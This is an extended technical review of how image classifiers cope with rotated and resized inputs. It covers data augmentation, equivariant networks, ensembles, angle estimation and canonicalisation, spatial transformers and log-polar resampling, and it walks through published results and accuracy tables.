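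On STL-10 photographs, random rotation and resizing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 82.7% to 37.6%, and the similarity network's from 85.3% to 63.4%. A group-convolution network designed to handle both changes fell from 84.1% to 58.3%. The similarity network's drop was about half the ordinary network's, but 22 points is still large for a network that is equivariant in theory. The theory assumes continuous images and a reliable estimate of local orientation, which flat or symmetrical patches cannot provide. Cropping and blurring may also account for some of the drop.

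According to Sun and Blu, the method takes about as much computation as ordinary convolution. By the figures they cite, DISCO takes more than five times as long to run as an ordinary network, and SESN, an earlier scale-equivariant design, takes more than 16 times as long.

### Ensembles trained on every orientation

The best theoretical argument for augmentation concerns ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove that an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks becomes exactly equivariant if the training set contains every image in every orientation.

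The proof uses the kernel that Perin and Deny applied to a hidden orientation. In the simplest case, turning two images by the same angle leaves their similarity k unchanged. With full augmentation, all orientations of a training image also have the same label and, by symmetry, the same weight α:

```
prediction(Tx) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, Tx)
               = Σ αᵢ k(T⁻¹xᵢ, x)       both images turned back
               = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)          the same training images in another order
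               = prediction(x)
```

These steps do not require x to resemble the training images, so the ensemble is invariant even on unfamiliar data. The result also holds at every stage of training. This invariance does not contradict Perin and Deny, because hiding the upright 5s makes the third line false. An invariant ensemble can still misclassify an unfamiliar image in the same way at every angle.

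*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) later proved that the result does not depend on infinite width. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that augmented ensembles converge to ensembles of group-convolution networks as the networks' width goes to infinity. In its MNIST experiments with networks of ordinary width, the outputs of the two kinds of ensemble became more similar as the ensembles grew. Most individual augmented networks are still not equivariant, because their errors cancel only when their outputs are averaged.

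Gerken and Kessel tested real ensembles by training on clothing images in 4, 8 or 16 orientations and testing on digits. They counted how many orientations of a digit received the same class as the upright copy. Leaving out the upright copy itself gives these shares:

| Method | 4 orientations | 8 orientations | 16 orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One augmented network | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 100 augmented networks | 95% | 96% | 95% |
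| Built-in symmetry | 100% | 96% | 94% |

A single augmented network kept its prediction for about four in five rotated copies, even though it had never trained on digits. This fits the partial transfer that Kvinge and colleagues found. The network with built-in symmetry was fully invariant to quarter turns but lost some invariance at finer angles because of interpolation. The ensemble matched it at those angles.

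The drawback is having to train and run 100 networks, but smaller ensembles also help. An ensemble of five networks trained on microscope images of colorectal tissue was more invariant than its members when tested on artificially generated images unlike the training data.

### When data and computation are plentiful

If augmentation can teach the symmetry, enough data and computation might make built-in symmetry unnecessary. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulations of colliding three-dimensional objects. It compared an ordinary transformer with one with built-in symmetry under three-dimensional rotations, shifts and reflections.

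With few training examples, the equivariant transformer performed far better than an ordinary transformer trained without augmentation. With augmentation, the ordinary transformer matched it after thousands of epochs. When each example appeared only once in training, augmentation made no difference because the data already had enough variety.

Built-in symmetry kept its advantage in computation. With unlimited data and the same nominal number of arithmetic operations C, the fitted test losses were

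```
ordinary transformer        1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant transformer     0.14 / C^0.236
```

At 10¹⁸ operations, the equivariant transformer's loss is about half the ordinary transformer's. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. However, Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same nominal number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. A tenfold slowdown would remove most of the equivariant transformer's advantage, though better software could restore it.

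Larger networks did not make up for missing symmetry in Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*. One of their tasks was to divide three-dimensional shapes into parts, such as the wings and tail of an aeroplane. The score is the overlap between predicted and true parts, in per cent:

| Network | Aligned shapes | Randomly rotated shapes |
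|---|---|---|
| Equivariant to shifts only | 85.2 | 31.6 |
| Equivariant to shifts only, enlarged | 85.4 | 32.8 |
| Equivariant to shifts and rotation | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| The same, with a reference orientation | 85.4 | 85.4 |

Enlarging the network made each epoch take about ten times as long and barely changed either score. In the group's experiments with molecules, the best rotation-equivariant networks also took about ten times as long per epoch as the simplest ones. The paper treats rotated shapes as unlike the training data, so this result shows the value of symmetry on unseen orientations but not how well augmentation would have done. Both comparisons use three-dimensional data, so their numbers may not apply to photographs.

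### Tasks where orientation carries meaning

On aligned shapes, the rotation-equivariant network did slightly worse than the network with shift symmetry alone, perhaps because it could not use the shapes' common orientation. Vadgama and colleagues restored this information by giving the network a reference frame, a set of axes that marks the object's standard orientation. The frame turns with the object, so the network stays equivariant but can distinguish top from bottom. This works only if the frame is available at test time.

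Without such information, an invariant network must give the same answer for an object and a rotated copy of it. This does no harm with tissue under a microscope, which has no upright position. The effect can also be small for digits. Sun and Blu's network still classified 99.1% of upright digits correctly, so it could evidently tell most 6s from 9s, probably by details of the handwriting. But no invariant network can distinguish an arrow pointing left from one pointing right, because each is exactly a half turn of the other.

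Augmentation is more flexible because a training set can include only rotations of up to 30 degrees, or rotate everything except the arrows. Group convolution cannot stop at 30 degrees, because a group must contain every combination of its members, and repeated 30-degree turns eventually cover the full circle. To let the network distinguish left from right, its designer can leave out the final pooling over orientations and have an ordinary last layer weight them separately, but the network's answer may then change when the image turns.

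## Estimating the rotation and undoing it before classification

Augmentation and built-in symmetry change the classifier. Another approach keeps an ordinary network trained on upright images, but estimates each image's angle and rotates it upright before classifying it. Researchers call this canonicalisation because it maps all rotated copies of an image to one standard, or canonical, version. Resizing can correct an unusual size in the same way.

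A learned estimator processes the image once and outputs an angle. A search instead rotates the image to many candidate angles, scores each copy using the classifier's confidence or a separate model, and keeps the best one. Voting also uses rotated copies, but it combines their predictions instead of choosing one.

A search over a full set of rotations has a useful guarantee. With four quarter turns, the candidates are:

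```
from the upright image:             0°    90°   180°   270°
from the image turned by 90°:      90°   180°   270°     0°
```

Both lists contain the same four images, so the same one gets the best score and the classifier receives the same input. This holds for any scoring rule, apart from ties and lost pixels. But the classifier may do badly on the chosen copy, as Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. A rule that always prefers upside-down cars is consistent but doesn't help a classifier trained on upright ones.

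### Predicting an angle on a circle

Angles are awkward to predict because 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers but only 2 degrees apart on the circle. Woehrer compared five forms of output:

- **Direct angle:** one number, with a loss that measures the shorter way round the circle.
- **Unit vector:** the cosine and sine of the angle.
- **Phase-shifting coder:** three cosines, offset from one another by a third of a circle.
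- **Classification:** 360 classes, one per degree.
- **Circular Gaussian:** the same 360 classes, but with a training target that gives nearby angles part of the probability.

The full comparison used sixteen pretrained networks and 1,474 training photographs with a clear upright direction. The median error across networks was 15.4 degrees for predicting the angle directly and between 2.2 and 3.3 degrees for the other four methods. Plain classification sometimes failed to train, probably because it penalises a 1-degree error as much as a 180-degree error. Spreading its targets over neighbouring classes removed these failures, and one network trained this way reached an error of 0.81 degrees.

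Woehrer then trained three of the sixteen networks on COCO, a much larger collection of everyday photographs. The best combination was the circular Gaussian with ConvNeXt V2 Base. Trained on about 117,000 photographs, it had a mean error of 3.76 degrees over three runs, compared with 6.09 degrees for the strongest earlier model on the same test images.

The median error was only 1.2 degrees, so a few large errors account for much of the mean. In one of the three runs, 97.3% of predictions were within 10 degrees, 0.9% were off by about 90 degrees and 0.6% by at least 170. The last two groups contribute about 1.9 degrees to the mean, or roughly half of it. These large errors typically occurred on close-ups and symmetrical scenes.

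Woehrer did not attach a classifier, but the effect of these errors on one can be estimated. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of photographs right when they are within 10 degrees of upright and 50% otherwise. Correction leaves 97.3% of photographs within 10 degrees, so the classifier would score 0.973 × 90 + 0.027 × 50, or 88.9%. The loss is only 1.1 percentage points, provided the images resemble those on which the estimator was trained.

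### How JPEG compression gives the angle away

Researchers usually create training examples for rotation estimation by rotating upright photographs and cropping away the empty corners. Most of these photographs are JPEG files, in which compression leaves a faint grid of blocks that rotates with the content. Because the grid looks the same after a quarter turn, a grid tilted by 20 degrees could mean a rotation of 20, 110, 200 or 290 degrees. A network can measure the tilt precisely from the grid and use the content to choose among the four angles.

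Some of Woehrer's networks did this. One had a mean error of 2.84 degrees on the usual test images but 24.45 degrees after they were saved once more as high-quality JPEGs. To isolate the cue, Woehrer gave the same network rotated noise textures, which have no upright direction. By chance, 11.1% of its predictions should fall within 5 degrees of the grid's angle:

| Texture before rotation | Predictions within 5° of the grid angle |
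|---|---|
| Never compressed | 12.9% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 42.1% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 78.1% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 96.1% |

In another test, Woehrer blurred away each photograph's original grid and added a new one, tilted 20 degrees from the content. Two networks' angle estimates followed the false grid on 97% of the images, but the networks still identified the correct quarter of the circle on about 90%.

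The methods with 360 classes relied on the grid most, perhaps because any cue that makes the estimate more precise helps separate one-degree classes. The errors of the unit-vector and phase-shifting methods rose by at most 1.2 degrees when the test images were saved again.

Recompressing every training image after rotating and cropping it adds a grid that is aligned with the frame and so carries no information about the angle. Woehrer also varied the interpolation method, so the separate effect of each step is unknown. After this training, all networks except those with the direct-angle output followed a false grid on at most 6% of images. The 3.76-degree figure comes from this corrected procedure.

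A photograph taken with a tilted camera also has a grid aligned with its frame. A network that relies on the rotated grid would therefore probably fail on the photograph, despite scoring better on the usual test. Woehrer did not test such photographs.

### When a wrong angle looks more confident

In *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images*, Boominathan, Srinivas and Babu (2016) argued for searching over rotation angles instead of estimating the angle directly. Their reason was that a network that only has to recognise an upright photograph can be simpler than one that has to learn what photographs look like at every angle. They trained a network to detect upright images and used an optimiser to choose which of 180 angles to try.

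Labelling training images within 10 degrees of upright as upright made the score change more gradually with angle. The optimiser then needed about 9 trials per image instead of 19. In an image-retrieval test, correcting the rotation improved results at quarter and half turns but made them slightly worse at other angles.

Using the classifier's own confidence avoids the need for a detector, but training on upright images does nothing to make the classifier less confident on tilted ones. Li, Armstrong and Xu (2026), in *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees*, measured the consequences on MNIST. Their models were not neural networks but small groups of decision trees, in which each decision depends on a weighted sum of pixels. The search tried rotations of −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 degrees and kept the one for which the image lay furthest from the decision boundaries. One of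 their models had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Rotation of the test digits | −60° | −40° | −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 17.7 | 37.5 | 75.1 | 92.4 | 77.3 | 37.3 | 17.6 | 50.7 |
| With search | 43.0 | 57.5 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 55.5 | 39.6 | 53.5 |

The search more than doubled accuracy at 60 degrees, although its largest correction still left the digits tilted by 20 degrees. But it lowered accuracy on upright digits by 32 points. The candidates included zero rotation, so the search must have turned at least 32% of the upright digits when the model would have classified them correctly as they were. Accuracy also fell at 20 degrees. Mean accuracy rose by less than 3 points, and would have fallen if most test digits had been upright. The paper suggests favouring zero rotation, or turning the image only if confidence rises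 by more than a set amount. The experiment used a single training run, but a loss of 32 points on 10,000 digits is far too large to be sampling error.

*Tilt your Head* (Schmidt and Stober, 2024) reports the same weakness in convolutional networks. A network trained on upright clothing images became more confident when the images were turned by 90 degrees, apparently because its detectors for horizontal edges responded strongly. Confidence could also rise when an image was shrunk or enlarged until the object was barely recognisable.

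Their method therefore looks for a sharp peak in confidence instead of the highest value. It averages several runs of the network with some units randomly switched off, smooths the result over neighbouring angles and measures how far each value stands above its neighbours. With invented numbers:

```
             previous angle   this angle   next angle   2 × middle − neighbours
near 0°            3              5            3                  4
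near 90°           5.5            6            6                  0.5
```

Confidence is highest near 90 degrees, but the rule chooses the peak near 0. Schmidt and Stober tested the rule on images rotated by any angle and moderately resized and slanted. It raised a small network's accuracy from 50% to 89% on MNIST without the 9s, and from 32% to 66% on traffic signs. On clothing images, where confidence had been misleading, accuracy rose only from 26% to 38%.

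They also used ImageNet objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. For ConvNeXt, the search raised accuracy from 42.4% to 54.7% on rotated objects, but only from 53.2% to 56.4% on resized ones. Adding shifts to the search sometimes moved the image towards the background, in one example to a lakeside instead of the slice of pizza in front of it.

The scale-channel network FovMax could learn during training to respond weakly at the wrong size, but a classifier with a search added after training has not learned to do this.

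### Turning the features back instead of the image

A spatial transformer is a module that learns the correction together with the classifier. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, built it from three parts. A small localisation network outputs six numbers, a grid generator uses them to calculate where each output pixel should come from, and a sampler interpolates the brightness there:

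```
source x  =  a·x + b·y + c
source y  =  d·x + e·y + f
```

These six numbers can describe any combination of rotation, resizing, slanting and shifting. The output changes smoothly with them almost everywhere, so ordinary training on class labels can adjust the localisation network without labelled angles. On rotated digits, the module reduced a convolutional network's error from 1.2% to 0.7%.

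That training set contained rotated digits. In the tests by Schmidt and Stober, a spatial transformer trained on ordinary MNIST scored 49.8% on the transformed digits, no better than the plain network's 50.2%. Ordinary MNIST rarely requires the localisation network to rotate an image, so training on it does not teach the network to do so.

Jaderberg and colleagues also wrote that the module could go at any point in a network, where it would transform feature maps instead of the image. This works for shifts but not, in general, for rotation. Filtering a turned image gives the map of a backward-turned filter w′, itself turned with the image. Turning the map back therefore leaves the wrong filter in place:

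```
map of the turned image          [f ⋆ w′](r⁻¹x)
the same map, turned back        [f ⋆ w′](x)
map of the original image        [f ⋆ w](x)
```

*Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* (Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg, 2020) illustrates this with a network that has one feature map for the letter W and another for M. After a half turn, a W activates the M map. Turning both maps back moves the response to the right place but leaves it in the M map. Scaling adds a further problem, because a filter that covered the whole object may cover only part of it after enlargement, and resizing the map cannot recover what the filter missed. Turning the maps back does work if the layer's features are already rotation-invariant, but such features discard the direction of edges. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition*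 (2020) gives the proof, including for networks with several layers.

Finnveden and colleagues compared the options on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction, in training as well as testing. Before correction, such angles have a standard deviation of about 52 degrees:

| What the module transforms | Standard deviation of the corrected angle | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain network) | – | 1.71% |
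| Input image | 23.2° | 1.08% |
| Feature maps after the first layer | 47.2° | 1.32% |
| Input image, using the classifier's first-layer features to find the angle | 18.7° | 0.98% |

The module inside the network barely corrected the rotation but still reduced the error, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The last version shows that a localisation network can use the classifier's features as long as the correction is applied to the original image. On photographs of house numbers, using features from all eight convolutional layers in this way gave an error of 3.26%, compared with 4.00% when the module transformed the eighth layer's maps and 3.88% for the plain network.

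### Using a pretrained model to choose the view

Learned canonicalisation trains a scoring network for a particular dataset and searches for the transformation with the best score. Singhal and colleagues replaced this network with existing pretrained models in a method called FoCAL. For rotated photographs it tries eight orientations, 45 degrees apart, and scores them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The score, which the search minimises, compares the image with the names of all the classes:

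```
E  =  mean similarity to all class names  −  0.5 × highest similarity
```

A typical view should match one name well and most of the others poorly. CLIP learned from photographs that are mostly upright, so its score should favour upright views. FoCAL then passes the chosen view to the classifier. On ImageNet, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Correction | ResNet-50, upright | ResNet-50, turned | Vision transformer, upright | Vision transformer, turned | CLIP, upright | CLIP, turned |
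|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 | 58.8 | 77.1 | 67.0 |
| FoCAL | 64.4 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Correct angle known | 73.3 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |

Even with the correct angle (last row), ResNet-50 loses 2.5 points on turned photographs, because rotating, cropping and turning back removes part of the image. It loses another 8.4 points to wrong angles, while CLIP loses only 1.4, probably because CLIP already tolerates rotation better.

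Correction again lowers accuracy on upright images. ResNet-50 loses 8.9 points on them and gains 13.4 on randomly rotated ones, so correction raises its overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the photographs are randomly rotated and the rest are upright. For CLIP the threshold is about 22%.

FoCAL did better than PRLC, a trained canonicaliser from 2023. With PRLC canonicalisers trained on smaller datasets, ResNet-50 reached 59.2% accuracy on rotated ImageNet photographs. On the datasets PRLC had been trained for, FoCAL led by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points on rotated images. When CLIP was the classifier, accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 photographs was 93.7% with FoCAL, 82.8% with averaging over transformed copies, and 65.4% without correction.

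### Objects without an upright position, and the cost of searching

A square has four equally good upright positions that look identical, so the search can pick any of them. A moth photographed from above is harder because its orientations look different and none is the natural one. The search only needs to choose consistently, but if several views score almost equally, a small change in the pixels can decide between them. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports such an effect even with an equivariant estimator. Rotation pushes the corners out of the frame, and the missing pixels can change the predicted angle.

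Mixed orientations also make canonicalisers difficult to train. The usual method assumes that all training images are aligned, but *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (Schmidt and Stober, 2025) argues that real collections of insect and bird photographs never are. A canonicaliser trained on misaligned images may memorise the exceptions or fail to learn any consistent orientation. Schmidt and Stober therefore realign the training set during training. Every few epochs, they take the images with the highest loss, about 1% of the total in the best setting, and rotate them by the canonicaliser's own estimate.

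On rotated bird photographs, this method raised accuracy to the level of ordinary augmentation. On moths that were both rotated and shrunk, it beat the other canonicalisers but not augmentation, which trained the classifier on the same transformations used in the test. The method also depends on the collection having one dominant orientation. If all orientations are equally common, there is no dominant orientation to recover, but correction is also less necessary because the classifier's training images already include every orientation.

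An estimator adds one run of a second network for each image. A search takes more computation because it has to score every candidate. With eight orientations, FoCAL took about 2.6 trillion arithmetic operations per photograph, compared with 0.33 trillion for CLIP alone. Some versions also use an image generator for scoring, and the researchers estimate that five generator steps per orientation would raise the computation to about 56 times that of plain classification. Running the candidates in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

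Running the search only on images that are not already upright would save most of this computation and avoid much of the harm to upright images. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues distinguished upright images from turned ones with 95% accuracy by comparing each image's score with its scores after a quarter turn in each direction.

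## Resampling ImageNet photographs in log-polar coordinates

Undoing a rotation before classification requires an estimate of the angle, and wrong estimates reduce accuracy. Log-polar mapping doesn't need this estimate, but it does need a good centre. It resamples the image by angle and by the logarithm of distance from that centre, so turning or enlarging the image about the centre only shifts the resampled picture, and convolution already copes with shifts.

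In primates, the retina maps onto the visual cortex in a roughly log-polar pattern, with a large area for the centre of gaze and progressively less for the surroundings. Pramod and Deza (2026) write in *Foveation* that engineers in the 1990s adopted such mappings mainly to reduce the number of pixels a machine had to process.

### Rotation and zoom as shifts

Each point (x, y) gets two new coordinates, which depend on the centre (x₀, y₀):

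```
ρ = log₂ √( (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² )
θ = direction of (x, y) as seen from (x₀, y₀)

turn by φ about the centre:     (ρ, θ)  →  (ρ, θ + φ)
zoom by s about the centre:     (ρ, θ)  →  (ρ + log₂ s, θ)
```

In *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2026) sample 224 angles and 224 distances, which gives a picture of the size that standard networks expect. The distances run from 1/32 to 1, where 1 is half the width of the image, so their base-2 logarithm, ρ, runs from −5 to 0. Rotating the image by 90 degrees shifts the log-polar picture by 56 columns, a quarter of the angular axis. A twofold zoom adds 1 to every ρ, which shifts the picture by a fifth of the radial axis, or about 45 rows.

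A short horizontal line shows why the centre matters. It starts at (0.25, 0) and ends at (0.5, 0), with the centre of the mapping at (0, 0):

```
                      ρ of the two ends     θ of the two ends
original              −2       −1           0°      0°
turned by 90°         −2       −1           90°     90°
enlarged twofold      −1        0           0°      0°
moved up by 0.25      −1.5     −0.84        45°     27°
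```

After the rotation or scaling, the line still covers one unit of ρ at a single angle. After the translation, it covers only 0.66 units and becomes a slanted curve, so a filter that fitted the original line no longer fits it.

Rotating an image about its centre shifts its log-polar version along the angle axis θ. Convolution preserves shifts, so the network produces the same feature maps as for the original image, shifted along θ, and global average pooling then removes the shift. On the original image, each filter rotates with its direction from the centre and grows with its distance from it. Because resampling converts rotation into a shift once, before the first layer, the network doesn't need to compute a separate map for each filter orientation, as group convolution does.

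Log-polar resampling turns rotation and scaling into shifts, but a convolutional network is invariant to these shifts only under certain conditions. The angular axis is a circle, so the last column borders the first, but an ordinary convolutional layer pads both edges with zeros. The radial axis has ends, so zooming in pushes the outer part of the image off the grid, and zooming out pushes the middle inside the innermost circle, where the grid takes no samples. Subsampling also limits invariance, as it does for ordinary shifts. ResNet-101 reduces 224 columns to 7, a factor of 32, so exact invariance holds only for rotations that shift the image by a multiple of 32 columns, which is a multiple of about 51 degrees.

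### Learning the centre and joining the edges

*Polar Transformer Networks* (Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues, 2017) used a small convolutional network to set the centre of the log-polar mapping. The network computes a map of values over the image, and the centroid of that map becomes the centre. Because the centroid depends on every value in the map, ordinary training on class labels can adjust it. Using the position of the highest value instead would impede training, because its gradient is zero at all other positions.

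They tested this on cluttered images of 96 by 96 pixels, with digits at any orientation, at any position and at 1 to 2.4 times their original size:

| Input to the classifier | Error |
|---|---|
| Log-polar, learned centre | 5.0% |
| Ordinary image | 11.7% |
| Image corrected by a spatial transformer | 12.4% |
| Log-polar, centre of the frame | 15.5% |

Log-polar mapping with the centre fixed in the middle of the frame did worse than no mapping. The spatial transformer did no better than the plain network, perhaps because it had to estimate rotation and size as well as position, whereas finding the centre requires estimating only two coordinates. On rotated MNIST, however, where the digits are close to the middle, a fixed centre reduced a small network's error from 5.8% to 2.6%, and a learned centre reduced it to 1.8%.

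Those training sets contained the same rotations and sizes as the test sets. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *CyCNN*, also trained on upright images and tested on images turned by random angles from the full circle. They fixed the centre in the middle of the image and joined the two ends of the angular axis, by padding each edge of every feature map with values from the opposite edge. The table shows accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 photographs, in per cent, for versions of a network called VGG19:

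| Training images | Ordinary input | Log-polar input | Log-polar input, joined edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 32.6 | 37.3 | 55.9 |
| Upright, randomly shifted | 37.2 | 45.9 | 68.0 |
| Randomly rotated | 85.6 | 72.0 | 71.7 |
| Randomly rotated and shifted | 83.6 | 80.1 | 78.9 |

For networks trained on upright images, the log-polar mapping alone added less than 5 points, and joining the opposite edges of the mapped image added almost 19 more. Kim and colleagues explain this with the example of a lion's face. If a rotation puts the seam between the lion's eyes, the eyes end up at opposite edges of the mapped image, and no filter covers both unless those edges are joined.

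Random shifts in training added another 12 points. The objects in CIFAR-10 are not all centred, and a network with log-polar input has to learn what an off-centre object looks like. With random rotation in training, the ordinary network was about 14 points better than the log-polar network with joined edges. Once the training set covers every angle, the log-polar mapping adds little, and it still lowers accuracy by distorting off-centre objects.

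### ImageNet with the centre on the photograph or on the object

Jérémie and colleagues applied the idea to full-size photographs by taking a ResNet-101 already trained on ImageNet and retraining it on log-polar images. Accuracy stabilised within two passes through the data, even though the network had learned its filters from ordinary photographs.

The log-polar grid covers only the circle that touches the edges of the frame, so the same network was retrained, as a control, on ordinary photographs with everything outside this circle masked. The mask also prevents empty corners from appearing when a photograph is rotated.

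Both versions come in two forms. The first is centred on the middle of the photograph. The second is centred on the middle of the bounding box that human annotators drew around the object, and is cropped to the smallest square that contains the box. The object-centred networks began as the networks trained on the first form and were then trained further on these crops. Testing also used the boxes, so the results depend on the object's location already being known.

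For the sweep, Jérémie and colleagues turned 50,000 test photographs around the full circle in steps of 15 degrees. For the worst case, they chose the angle with the highest loss separately for each photograph and checked the prediction there. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Upright | Worst single angle | Worst angle for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7 | 66.8 | 46.1 |
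| Masked, photograph-centred | 78.5 | 64.3 | 39.3 |
| Masked, object-centred | 82.5 | 68.1 | 37.4 |
| Log-polar, photograph-centred | 74.3 | 71.6 | 47.0 |
| Log-polar, object-centred | 77.4 | 76.4 | 55.4 |

(Some of the falls stated in the paper differ by up to about 2 points from the differences between its accuracies.)

The object-centred log-polar network loses only 1 point of accuracy at its worst angle, whereas the masked control loses more than 14. On upright photographs, the log-polar network is 5 points less accurate than the control, because the mapping discards detail away from the centre and adds none in the middle.

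The original ResNet-101 lost only 15 points at its worst angle, which is surprisingly little given that ResNet-50 lost about 24 on average on rotated photographs in the FoCAL tests. Some current training recipes for such networks include random rotation, so some angles in the sweep may not have been new to it. All the retrained networks started from the same weights, so the masked controls are the fairest comparison.

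In the worst case, centring on the object increases the log-polar network's lead over its own control from almost 8 points to 18. Without centring, the log-polar network reaches 47.0%, less than 1 point above the original network.

The geometry does not predict this, because Jérémie and colleagues rotated each photograph about the centre of the mapping, so even an off-centre object should only shift along the angular axis. But an object far from the centre falls where the grid is coarse, and it shares the picture with whatever is in the middle. This probably makes the network's prediction less confident, so that a small disturbance is enough to change it. The object-centred crops also remove background and make objects more similar in size, so position may not be the only reason for the gain. With the same crops, the masked network's worst-case accuracy fell slightly.

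### Why a flat curve hides so many failures

The network loses only 1 point of accuracy at its worst single angle, but 22 points when the worst angle is chosen separately for each photograph. Accuracy changes little with angle because a rotation that makes some predictions wrong corrects nearly as many others. If the same photographs failed at every angle, per-photograph worst-case accuracy would be about 76%. If failures at the 24 angles were independent, it would be 0.77²⁴, or about 0.2%. The measured 55.4% is much closer to the first figure, so most predictions are stable, but at least 22% of the photographs are classified correctly when upright and incorrectly at their worst angle.

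Exact invariance would rule out both kinds of change, so the network's invariance must be approximate. A 15-degree rotation shifts the log-polar picture by 9⅓ columns, which is neither a whole number nor a multiple of 32, so both interpolation and subsampling alter the features. Rotating the photograph before resampling it also adds a second interpolation. Esteves and colleagues had already noticed that rotated digits give slightly different log-polar pictures, so networks with log-polar input still benefit from rotated training images. Such small differences can easily swap two similar classes in the network's predictions.

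The seam seems to matter less here than in CyCNN. Jérémie and colleagues also used wrap-around padding but found that it had little effect overall. Image size may explain the difference. VGG19 shrinks a CIFAR-10 image from 32 pixels across to a few positions, so nearly every late feature touches an edge, whereas ResNet-101 starts from 224 pixels and still has seven columns in its last maps.

The 55.4% is also an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, partly because the test can miss failures between the angles it tries. It can also miss failures at those angles, because it scores each photograph only at the angle with the highest loss. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 30% at one angle and no other class more than 10%. At another angle, it gives the correct class 40% but a wrong class 50%. The loss is higher at the first angle, so the test uses that angle and counts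 the photograph as correct, although the network misclassifies it at the second.

### Shrinking works better than enlarging

Jérémie and colleagues also resized the photographs by factors from 0.1 to 10. They searched for the worst factor only between 0.1 and 1, because enlarging by 10 drives every network's accuracy towards zero. At the worst factor, the object-centred log-polar network had 53.6% accuracy and the photograph-centred one had 51.0%. The original network and both masked controls fell to chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

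The grid explains much of this. A photograph shrunk to a tenth of its width and height fills 1% of an ordinary frame. In log-polar coordinates it shifts by log₂ 10, or 3.3 units, along the radial axis, so it still occupies 1.7 of the 5 units, a third of the picture. But the network loses the part of the photograph inside the innermost circle, which is now about 10% of the area of the original circle.

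Even so, 53.6% seems high. A photograph 224 pixels wide is only about 22 pixels wide when shrunk to a tenth of its size, and an ordinary ResNet-50 already did badly at 64 pixels. The log-polar grid may have sampled the shrunken photograph at a finer resolution than a 224-pixel frame allows. In that case, part of the advantage comes from detail that a camera would not record for a distant object.

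On enlarged photographs, the log-polar networks lost accuracy faster than the ordinary ones. Enlargement pushes the outer parts of the object off the grid and fills the picture with a blurred view of the object's middle. The original network and the photograph-centred control did best at about twice the normal size, presumably because objects in whole photographs are often small. The control trained on object-centred crops did best at the normal size, as did the log-polar networks in both forms.

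To isolate the effect of the logarithm, Jérémie and colleagues suggest retraining with evenly spaced circles. Heruth made this comparison on a tiny scale, using the photographs of industrial parts. The training images were rotated but all had the original size:

| Size of the test object | Logarithmic spacing | Even spacing | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 72.6% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
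| 1.0 | 93.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| 1.4 | 89.9% | 89.8% | 81.0% |

Logarithmic spacing helped with shrunken parts and made no difference to enlarged ones. The figures are averages over five training runs, but the collection has only 80 photographs, so the small differences mean little.

### What a wrong centre costs

To test shifts, Jérémie and colleagues moved each photograph to 121 positions on an 11 by 11 grid, with pixels that left one side re-entering on the other. The table compares the two object-centred networks by their accuracy at the worst setting for each photograph:

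| Change to the photograph | Masked | Log-polar |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by any of the tested angles | 37.4% | 55.4% |
| Shrinking to as little as a tenth | chance | 53.6% |
| Shift to any of the 121 positions | 57.5% | 10.1% |

The log-polar network gains 18 points under rotation and loses 47 under shifts. The shift test is severe, because the worst position can put the object in a corner or split it across two edges, and even the control loses 25 points. Accuracy maps over the grid show a milder form of the same difference. The ordinary networks were about equally accurate at all positions, whereas the log-polar networks were most accurate near the middle and less accurate towards the edges.

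Heruth's small experiment suggests how precisely the crop must be centred. When the crop was misaligned by 10% of the image width, accuracy with logarithmic spacing fell from 93.3% to 72.5%, and at 20% it fell to 42.8%. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.4% at 10% and 56.7% at 20%. A simple program that separated the part from its plain background and centred the crop on it restored accuracy with logarithmic spacing to 93.3% at every offset.

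The choice of input depends on whether the object's position or its orientation is known in advance. Log-polar input suits a part alone on a conveyor belt, which is easy to centre but may lie at any angle. It suits street scenes less well, because most objects in them are upright and few are in the middle.

### Finding the centre in a photograph

A network whose output changes sharply when the centre moves away from an object can also be used to locate that object. Jérémie and colleagues cropped each photograph around 121 points and chose the point where the network gave the correct label the highest probability. This point lay inside the object's bounding box in 85.1% of photographs for the log-polar network, 78.7% for the masked network and 71.2% for the original.

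Accuracy at the chosen points was about 96% for both retrained networks and 97.7% for the original. The method uses the correct label to choose the point and has 121 chances to find a view that works, so these are not ordinary classification scores. Without the label, a search would have to rely on the network's confidence, which can be misleading, as the searches over rotation angles showed.

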